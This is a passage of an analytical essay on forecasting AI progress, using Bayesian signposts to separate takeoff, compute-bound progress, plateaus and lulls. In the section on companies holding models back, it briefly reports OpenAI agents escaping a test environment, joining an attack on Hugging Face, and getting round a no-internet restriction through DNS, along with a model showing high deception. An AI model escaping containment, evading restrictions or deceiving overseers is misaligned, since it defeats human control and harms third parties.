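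Google DeepMind's result and METR's cover different companies and use different indices and probably different baselines. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which makes the later rise look larger. Still, the contrast is some evidence about the cause. If AI assistance generally doubled the pace of research, some sign of it should appear at another leading laboratory where AI writes most of the code. The chance of a steady index at Google DeepMind might be 30% if AI labour explains Anthropic's acceleration, and 60% if the cause is specific to Anthropic, such as the late arrival of a training method. On those figures, the steady index favours a cause specific to Anthropic by 2 to 1, or by less if Google DeepMind's staff were slower to adopt the best agents.

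Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, argues more broadly in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to stay very fast, but argues that each gain takes exponentially more resources than the last and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace.

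Naam also saw no runaway acceleration in the data, but that was in September, before METR published results from Anthropic's internal models, so this part of the case is now weaker. Naam's claim about the loop still stands, because it concerns whether progress can keep accelerating itself, and METR estimated only how fast progress is now. AI could double the pace of research once, after which harder problems would gradually slow it again. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early end to the acceleration, but a loop can be too weak to sustain itself even without a particular bottleneck.

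### Readings that would count against each explanation

The explanations for Anthropic's acceleration differ in what they predict about four measurements. The likelihoods below are rough judgements.

| Reading | AI labour | Research compute | Reasoning training arriving late | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute per researcher grew no faster after October 2025 than before | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
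| Gains at fixed training compute came at least twice as fast | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Controlled tests find staff less than twice as productive with AI | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AECI rises by more than 40 points in 2027 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Research compute per researcher is the measurement that could refute Tadepalli. If it grew no faster than before, that would favour AI labour over research compute by 10 to 1 as the explanation for the speed-up. Calculating it requires only Anthropic's accounts for the two periods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, what share of research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of all three. A series going back to 2024 could show whether research compute started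 growing faster, which a single snapshot can't. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

Measuring gains at fixed compute would test whether larger models explain the speed-up. Anthropic could train three models of modest size on the same compute budget, using its methods from October 2024, October 2025 and October 2026. If the improvement from 2025 to 2026 was at least twice that from 2024 to 2025, larger models would be a poor explanation. The result would not show whether AI labour or research compute was responsible, because both work by producing better methods. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, so the redacted material already includes something close to this measurement.

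The AI-labour explanation is weakest on productivity, because nearly all the evidence for very large gains is self-reported. The 12-fold figure comes from polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, criticised its sample size and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up of all work very unlikely at the time.

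Output figures are only slightly better. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A gain of that size would be enough for Tadepalli's explanation with a modest acceleration, but well short of Cotra's tenfold figure.

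Controlled experiments have given much lower numbers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that in early 2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. Their follow-up probably understated the gain, as noted earlier, and the time spent on a task is hard to measure when someone runs several agents at once. These studies also covered outside developers using public tools, while Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models. A fairer test would give randomly chosen Anthropic research teams the newest internal model a month before the others, and have the results judged by people who don't know which teams had it. A roughly threefold gain would fit Tadepalli's account of the main estimate, and a gain of eightfold or more would fit Cotra's.

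The last reading is whether the acceleration grows. AECI will gain about 29 points in 2027 if it keeps its recent slope, about 15 if it falls back to the earlier rate, and about 46 if it reaches three times the earlier rate. A gain above 40 points would favour AI labour over late reasoning training by about 12 to 1, because a method that arrives once should change the slope only once. It would also count against Naam's view of the loop, unless research compute had sped up too. If extra research compute is the cause, the acceleration should fade when Anthropic has no more chips to move from other uses and can't buy them any faster.

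Estimates of the acceleration have risen from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.9 in METR's assessment, but this doesn't yet show that the acceleration itself is growing. Each estimate fits one slope to the whole period since October 2025, and METR's used more models. A better check would compare the slope in successive half-years, but the index may soon be unable to support that comparison. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too. Unless Anthropic adds harder tasks, a slope that levels off in 2027 could reflect the limits of the test.

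## Telling a plateau from a temporary lull

If a capability index levels off, the test may have run out of hard questions, or progress may have stopped for years (a plateau) or paused for a few months (a lull). A plateau and a lull look the same on the index while they last.

### What silence shows

If progress continues and new capability records arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.5 a month (slightly below the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index), the probability of seeing none in t months is e^(−0.5t). A strict plateau produces no records, so the probability of seeing none is 1. The likelihood ratio for a plateau over continued progress is therefore e^(0.5t), which reaches 10 after 4.6 months without a record.

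An absence of new records doesn't separate a plateau from a lull, because a lull produces none either. But lulls end. If they end at a rate of 0.25 a month, or after four months on average, the probability that one is still going after t months is e^(−0.25t), and the likelihood ratio favoring a plateau over a lull reaches 10 after about 9.2 months. This leaves out the wait for the first record after the lull ends. Including it makes the probability of seeing no record 2e^(−0.25t) − e^(−0.5t), and the ratio then takes almost a year to reach 10.

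| Comparison and assumptions | Months of silence needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Plateau over continued progress, records at 0.5 a month | 4.6 |
| The same, records at 0.25 a month | 9.2 |
| The same, records at 0.5 a month, but a plateau still brings a tiny record every ten months | 5.8 |
| Plateau over lull, lulls last four months on average, no wait afterwards | 9.2 |
| The same, with the wait for the next record | 11.9 |
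| Lulls last two months on average, with the wait | 7.8 |
| Lulls last ten months on average, with the wait | 25 |

The average length of a lull matters most, but there are too few past lulls to estimate it well. The prior also matters. For example, when a period without new records begins, someone might assign a 70% chance to an ordinary gap between records, 24% to a lull and 6% to a plateau.

| Months without a record | Ordinary gap | Lull | Plateau |
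|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 4.6 | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| 9.2 | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| 12 | 2% | 27% | 71% |

After 4.6 months, the main conclusion is that something has changed, and a lull is still twice as likely as a plateau.

The simple formula can mislead badly, as GPT-4's long lead on the index shows. After 11 months without a record, the formula would have favoured a plateau over continued progress by about 250 to 1, but progress then resumed. Fewer companies were competing in 2023, so a rate of 0.25 records a month may be fairer, but that still gives 16 to 1. Records also tend to cluster, because companies respond to each other's launches. This makes long gaps more common than the formula implies, so the ratios above are too high.

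### Watching for a change

Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. Observations follow one pattern until an unknown date and another afterwards, and an observer wants to notice the change quickly without too many false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the trade-off between stopping too early and being so cautious that one notices the change long after it happens.

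A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The observer adds up the weight of evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. If records are the only data, each new record resets the total and each month without one adds about 2.2 decibans, so the total reaches 10 decibans after 4.6 months without a record.

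Someone who starts the clock once, on a date fixed in advance, has a 10% chance of wrongly reaching 10 to 1 while progress continues. Restarting the clock after every record makes a false alarm certain eventually, because one gap in ten is long enough to reach 10 to 1. The first false alarm would come after 18 months on average. Waiting for 9.2 months without a record would raise that average to more than 16 years.

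Scores contain more information than a count of records, but they are noisy. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the average delay in detecting a change as roughly the strength of evidence required divided by the evidence in a typical observation. If the errors follow a normal curve, doubling their size cuts the evidence per observation to a quarter, so detection takes about four times as long. In the paper's simulations, a shift as large as the typical error took about seven observations to detect with a 12% chance of a false alarm, and 14 with a chance of about 0.6%. If comparable models came out every two months, that would be 14 and 28 months. In another example, a shift a tenth as large as the typical error took about 500 observations to detect.

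Pooling many benchmarks helps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and looked for a bend in the trend. With moderate noise, they found it within two to three months. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long, and their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A stall would probably be harder to spot this way, because their trend uses only models that advanced the frontier, and there are no such models during a plateau.

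### Signposts that depend on the cause

Waiting for new records is slow, so it helps to find out why they stopped. The table gives rough likelihoods for four findings after six months without a new record.

| Finding | Plateau | Lull | If true, ratio for plateau | If false, ratio for lull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research compute kept growing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 10 |
| No leading laboratory is improving by any training method | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
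| Extra compute brings smaller gains at every scale than a year ago | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Unreleased models are no better than public ones | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 12 |

If lulls last four months on average, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 is as informative as another five and a half months without an advance. The findings on compute and unreleased models are much better at ruling out a plateau than at confirming one.

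Compute is on the list because a slowdown that followed a chip shortage would point to progress being limited by compute, not to a plateau. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same logic to accelerations and proposes checking whether training or experimental compute departed from its trend at the same time. The comparison has to allow for a delay, since a model released today reflects the chips its developer had some months ago.

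A failed training run or a bad choice of method usually affects one company. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 a year, a gap of about four months. If one leading company stalls, a rival should therefore soon set the next record. A stall at every company would need a common cause. Even that could be temporary if they all relied on the same method and it had stopped producing gains, which is why the finding also covers training methods.

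To measure returns to compute, a developer trains models of several sizes with the same recipe and sees how much each increase in compute adds. A disappointing result from only the largest run may be due to a bug or poor data, while a flattening of the whole curve probably has a deeper cause. A limit that affects only the very largest models would look like a failed run at first, so the table allows a 30% chance of missing it. Outsiders can hardly use this signpost. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute added about 0.46 units within Meta's Llama 2 family and only 0.28 within Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence of falling returns, because each family had just four models and Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, which they could not explain.

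### The stagnation claims of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news reports claimed that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs, and many commentators concluded that AI had hit a "wall". Two signposts from around that time counted against a plateau. In September, OpenAI's o1 preview had shown that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked, so one training method was improving quickly. In December, OpenAI demonstrated an unreleased model, o3, and Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its benchmark results were well beyond what people had anticipated. Because o3 used the same approach as o1, multiplying the two likelihood ratios without adjustment would count some of the evidence twice.

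Ho and colleagues later found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. So the reports may have been right about pre-training, but it was a mistake to infer that AI as a whole had stalled.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the wall. It was OpenAI's largest model so far and it did not reason at length before answering. These are Ho and colleagues' estimates for it and some of its neighbours:

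| Model | Released | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1 (high) | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 set no record, because o1 was already ahead of it, but it did better as a test of pre-training than its reputation suggests. It gained about 0.4 units a year measured from GPT-4o and about 0.25 measured from GPT-4, compared with 0.35 a year for the frontier before the pace picked up in April 2024. Pre-training may have been producing somewhat smaller gains than before, but it was still improving models.

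GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they compared it with the jump they remembered from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was large, at 1.05 units, but only 0.14 of it arrived with GPT-5 itself. Models with other names had already delivered the rest. At the usual rate of 0.55 units a year, a gain of 0.14 takes about three months. GPT-5 came out just under four months after o3, so it was only slightly late.

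The most careful reassessment at the time was Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had thought there was a good case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. That did not happen, although companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. The horizon still grew faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt noted that the data also fitted a single jump at o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate.

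Greenblatt cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. These cuts shifted the forecast from very fast progress towards steady progress, not towards a plateau. Greenblatt took the 2025 figures as evidence that AI progress had not levelled off soon after GPT-4, but conceded that reinforcement learning might still run into diminishing returns. People who cited GPT-5 as proof of stagnation treated progress that was slower than optimists had hoped as if it had stopped.

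One reader suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, and that the release therefore revealed little about the best model it could build. Greenblatt replied, also on Redwood Research's blog, that most of the update came from the rest of the year's evidence. That is a good answer, because a year of results from several companies depends much less on one company's product decisions.

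Even so, Greenblatt's new forecast proved too slow. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. By April 2026, after results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo and colleagues had revised their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. METR's November figure was even shorter.

### When the tests are full

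A period without new records is evidence of a plateau only if the tests still had room for higher scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a one-year gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, which can't be repeated on the same test because scores stop at 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves little or no room for higher scores on those tests.

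Ho and colleagues' equation shows what happens near the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a model's capability rises enough to take its score from 50% to 73% on one test. On an easier test with the same slope, where the model already scored 98%, the same improvement would raise its score only to 99.3%. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, this smaller gain may not show up.

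Doubt about the tests also limits how strongly silence can support a plateau. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests are too easy to register further progress. The probability of silence under continued progress is then at least 0.3, however long the silence lasts, so the ratio for plateau over continued progress cannot exceed about 3.3. After 4.6 months of silence, the ratio is 2.7 instead of the 10 it would be without this doubt. An analyst should therefore check that the tests leave room for improvement before timing the silence, for example by requiring several hard tests on which the best model scores below 80%.

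Adding hard tests restores headroom, but the scores on them take time to become informative. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

### When companies hold models back

A laboratory can also slow its work on purpose. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that OpenAI had temporarily slowed scaling and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

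Seetharaman reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased model, Astra, was significantly more capable than the best public one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who looked only at public models that August could have missed this progress and thought OpenAI was stuck. OpenAI had delayed Astra's release partly because of that progress. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

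Within weeks, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for a second time, after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way on 20 September to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that this route was closed and had tested its defences further. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions.

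OpenAI probably cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, not because the model was disappointing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra tied for the top of the public index in November. A stalled company would have been unlikely to manage that so soon.

Analysts can allow for a laboratory's pause by excluding the records it would normally have set during that time. Suppose three laboratories each account for a third of all records, and one pauses for two months during a period with no new records. Excluding its expected output for those months lowers a ratio of 10 for plateau over continued progress to 7.2. The correction is small because the other two laboratories could still have set records. If all three had paused together, those months would not count as evidence for either scenario.

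Pauses, including joint ones, may become more common. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became a general rule, lulls would be longer and more frequent, and an analyst would need more months of silence before suspecting a plateau. The analyst would also need the dates of announced pauses and some evidence of what the held-back models can do.

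### When better products hide stalled models

The opposite mistake is to see progress where the models have stopped improving. Companies can still improve their products by adding search, memory and better tools, or by letting a model spend longer on each answer. They can also give ordinary users a model that only paying customers used to choose. Wildeford called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people", because the people who noticed the biggest change had not been using the best models before. In a plateau, these improvements could continue for a year or two and keep customers enthusiastic.

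Benchmarks don't fully prevent the mistake. Ho and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the instructions a model is given, its supporting software and the computing power it uses while answering. A company could therefore set a new record with an old model by changing these conditions.

A swap test can separate the new model's contribution from that of the software around it. Suppose an old coding product solves 50% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 70%. If the old model solves 66% with the successor's software and the same computing budget, the new model contributes only 4 of the 20 points. The tester should also try the new model with the old software, because some tools work only with a model good enough to use them.

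Sales figures can't replace such a test. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue about nine months after its release. The underlying models were improving rapidly at the time, but a better product on an unchanged model might also have sold very well. An analyst who waited for revenue to slow before suspecting a plateau could start timing it a year late.

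## Assembling a set in which every scenario has its own signposts

Most good indicators help with one comparison between scenarios but not much with the others. For example, falling returns to compute would point to a plateau, but steady returns hardly help to separate takeoff from compute-bound progress. For each pair of scenarios, a useful set therefore needs at least one indicator with a reading that is likely under the first and unlikely under the second, and another with a reading that is likely under the second and unlikely under the first.

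Computer scientists study a simpler version of this problem. *Tight (Double) Exponential Bounds for Identification Problems* (2024) defines Test Cover, where each test picks out some of the items in a collection. The task is to find a small number of tests such that, for every pair of items, some test picks out exactly one of the two. One test per pair is enough because the results are certain, so a negative result is as informative as a positive one. Signs of AI progress can go unseen, so each pair of scenarios needs two signposts, one pointing to each scenario.

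### The trouble with one-sided lists

Suppose an analyst watches for five independent signs of takeoff. Each has a 40% chance of appearing by a given date in a takeoff and a 5% chance under either compute-bound progress or a plateau. If none appears, that favours compute-bound progress over takeoff by (0.95/0.60)⁵, or about 10 to 1. But if there is a 50% chance in every scenario that companies keep all five signs out of public view, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. The absence of these signs also doesn't help distinguish compute-bound progress from a plateau.

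Compute-bound progress therefore needs its own signpost, and the chip supply may provide one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. These developers could therefore increase their compute faster than the world's stock of chips grows. Once they use most of that stock, their compute growth will depend more directly on chip production. If their compute growth and capability growth both slow at that point, that will be positive evidence for compute-bound progress.

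### Choosing indicators one at a time

The following procedure covers the pairs and avoids paying twice for the same information.

1. List the candidate indicators, with a likelihood for each reading under every scenario.
2. For each pair, in each direction, check whether any indicator has a "yes" that is at least 50% likely under one scenario and at least three times as likely as under the other. Look for new indicators where none does.
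3. Choose the indicator with the most mutual information, meaning the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the scenarios.
4. Recalculate what each remaining candidate would add to the indicators already chosen, and take the best. Repeat this step.
5. Stop when every pair has its signposts and the next candidate would add too little to be worth collecting.

The example below uses priors of 27% for takeoff, 45% for compute-bound progress, 18% for plateau and 10% for the residual scenario. The likelihoods are invented.

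| Indicator, read at the end of 2027 | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: the compute needed for a fixed performance falls at least twice as fast as in 2024 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Announcement: a company says its efficiency gains have doubled, based on the same data | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Tracking: companies' capability gains rise and fall with their research compute | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
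| Falling returns: extra compute brings smaller gains at every scale than a year earlier | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Record: a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Halt: a treaty, government order or war stops large training runs for six months | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The next table shows how many bits of information each candidate would add in each round. It assumes that the announcement disagrees with the efficiency figure 2% of the time in every scenario, and that the other indicators are independent within each scenario.

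| Indicator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.28 (chosen) | | | |
| Announcement | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracking | 0.23 | 0.21 (chosen) | | |
| Falling returns | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 (chosen) | |
| Record | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Halt | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 (chosen) |

The announcement is the second-best indicator on its own, but it adds nothing to the efficiency figure because it repeats the same data. If the company had used separate data, the announcement would have added 0.17 bits in the second round. The record ranks above the halt at first but below it by the end, because falling returns already provide much of the record's information about a plateau.

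The chosen indicators distinguish between every pair of the three named scenarios. Each cell gives the indicator for which a "yes" favours the row's scenario over the column's, along with its likelihood ratio.

| | Over takeoff | Over compute-bound | Over plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | | Efficiency, 4 | Efficiency, 16 |
| Compute-bound | Tracking, 3.8 | | Tracking, 5 |
| Plateau | Falling returns, 14 | Falling returns, 4.7 | |
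| Residual | Halt, 12 | Halt, 18 | Halt, 18 |

The set covers the residual scenario only partly, because a halt is just one of the futures that scenario includes. No "yes" answer favours a named scenario over the residual by more than 2.3 to 1, because the residual's likelihoods are closer to the middle of the range.

Together, the four indicators should remove about 0.69 of the initial 1.81 bits of uncertainty, or 38%. Adding the other two would still leave more than half of the initial uncertainty. This is normal for imperfect tests. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that some chance of error remains even after running every available test.

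Coverage has to take priority over information when the two conflict. If the prior for a plateau were 5%, falling returns alone would provide only 0.09 bits instead of 0.19, and an analyst who ranked signposts by information might drop the only one for a plateau. Only the absence of other signs could then raise the probability of that scenario.

### When choosing one at a time fails

With six candidate indicators, it is easy to check every set of four, since there are only 15. With 100 candidates and 15 places, there are about 250 quadrillion sets. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) reports that finding the most informative set is intractable even in some models where the probabilities are easy to calculate. Building the set by adding the best remaining indicator each time is a good substitute if indicators have diminishing returns,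 meaning that each adds less the more one already has. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) cites a guarantee that a set built this way is at least 63% as good as the best possible set. Mutual information has diminishing returns if readings are independent within each scenario.

The guarantee fails when indicators are useful only in combination. Suppose capability growth speeds up in half of all takeoffs and half of all compute-bound futures, and so does growth in research compute. In compute-bound futures the two always speed up together, and in takeoffs they never do. Neither indicator alone helps distinguish the scenarios, so the procedure would choose neither, but together they identify the scenario. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, identify this as the reason a search that looks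 one step ahead for information can do badly. For AI scenarios, the simplest remedy is to treat the combination as a single indicator, as with the efficiency and tracking indicators.

Golovin and colleagues also show how a search can waste effort on distinctions that don't matter. In their example, all but one of the hypotheses belong to the same class, and a single test shows whether the exception is true. With 100 hypotheses, a method that tries to eliminate them individually may need about 50 tests on average. An analyst with many versions of takeoff could make the same mistake by collecting indicators that separate those versions from each other. To avoid this, Golovin and colleagues draw lines only between hypotheses in different classes, weight each line by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities, and choose the test expected to cut the most weight.

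The best next indicator also depends on what the earlier ones showed. The falling-returns indicator would add 0.21 bits after a "no" on efficiency, but only 0.08 after a "yes", because a plateau is already improbable by then. An analyst who can make only a few measurements should therefore wait for each result before choosing the next indicator.

The example is also weak because takeoff would lose its only signpost if companies stopped publishing efficiency data. *Improved Approximability Result for Test Set with Small Redundancy* (2007) describes a stricter version of the problem from bioinformatics, in which at least r different tests must separate each pair. Two tests per pair would be a sensible target here, provided they come from different sources. The company's announcement would not work as a backup, because it would disappear along with the data behind it.

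### Newman's list, two years later

In January 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman set out a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence and derived signposts from the differences between them. On the slow path, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. On the fast path, it might be able to replace people in most economic activity within about four years. If the world was on the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of the signposts in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

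| Signpost for the fast path | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and spreads beyond mathematics and code | Capability index rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, but little evidence on tasks without clear answers | Half met |
| AI handles work too messy for a chat window | Week-long software tasks, but neither top model met Epoch AI's standard for its staff | Half met |
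| Models make fewer silly mistakes and resist trickery | No agreed measure | No score |
| Agents work for hours in open settings, with wide adoption | About 30,000 agents working at once inside Anthropic | Met |
| People give AI longer real tasks | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February | Met, at least in AI companies |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Leading companies' revenue growing faster each year | Probably met |
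| A larger model brings a broad jump, preferably in 2025 | GPT-4.5 set no record, and the apparent jump came with Claude Mythos in 2026 | Met late |
| Data-centre spending keeps growing geometrically | Four largest spenders up 84% in a year | Met |
| At least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | No fundamentally new model design in production | Not met on public evidence |
| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimates a doubled pace at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | Probably met at one company |

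The list worked well for showing that the slow path was wrong. The best evidence is task length, because on the slow path AI would have struggled with tasks that take people more than a few hours. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three hours, and models now manage tasks of about a week. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This growth also fits the slow path poorly, since that path included a temporary pullback in investment.

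Other successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Newman expected scores on mathematics benchmarks to keep rising on the slow path too, with gains limited to tidy problems that have clear answers, so the near-perfect scores of 2026 fit both paths. Only the spread of reasoning to untidy problems would distinguish them, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Almost every signpost describes the fast path, so the slow path can gain support only when something fails to happen. Newman's own description could supply positive signposts for the slow path, such as the largest companies cutting data-centre spending for two quarters in a row, or success on tasks longer than four hours staying flat through three successive models from the same company.

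The list is also a poor guide to whether a takeoff has begun. Newman's fast path combines rising data-centre budgets with AI-driven improvements in methods, so most of its signposts would also appear if progress were compute-bound. The exception is AI speeding up AI research. Newman thought this was probably the most important question, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it happening.

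Anthropic published internal figures in June 2026 and then invited METR in. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic could choose whether to admit METR and what to redact. The acceleration also has to be large to count against Newman's slow path, on which AI still makes researchers about twice as productive. Cotra inferred a much larger gain, four- to ninefold, from METR's estimate.

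### Which of Anthropic's measurements would help

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute proposed measurements of AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Only some of these measurements would distinguish takeoff from compute-bound progress.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure for AI's share of research. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*), on which "AI leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. AI at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous in August. A rise in the 26% share would be only modest evidence for takeoff, because AI could lead most research while chips still limited the pace of progress. Full autonomy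 in a sizeable share of research would be stronger evidence.

The oversight figures hardly help to tell the scenarios apart. 杨 reports that monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. That rate could fall because agents behave better or because the monitors become less strict, and either could happen in any scenario.

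Compute allocation is potentially the most useful indicator, but Anthropic's first snapshot shows only that safety work received about 6% of research compute in one week of July, not how fast research compute is growing. The company's stock-market filing comes closer to showing that growth. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Regular filings of this kind could show whether research spending sped up, though not how much of it paid for experiments.

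The table gives rough likelihoods for possible readings at the end of 2027.

| Reading | Takeoff | Compute-bound | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads at least 75% of research | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.5 for takeoff | 3 against |
| AI performs at least 10% of research with full autonomy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 for takeoff | 1.8 against |
| Monitors block half as large a share of agent decisions | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | None |
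| Safety receives over 10% of research compute | 0.40 | 0.40 | None | None |
| Progress stays at double its old pace without faster growth in research compute | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 for takeoff | 2.3 against |

The last reading combines compute allocation with a capability index, and either would be much less informative alone. It also depends on companies reporting their compute honestly. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details of the work. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to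 evade it. If that means 6% of all a company's compute, and research takes 60% of the total, the research figure could be wrong by about a tenth. That is accurate enough to tell whether Anthropic's research compute rose to 1.6 or 2.8 times its old trend.

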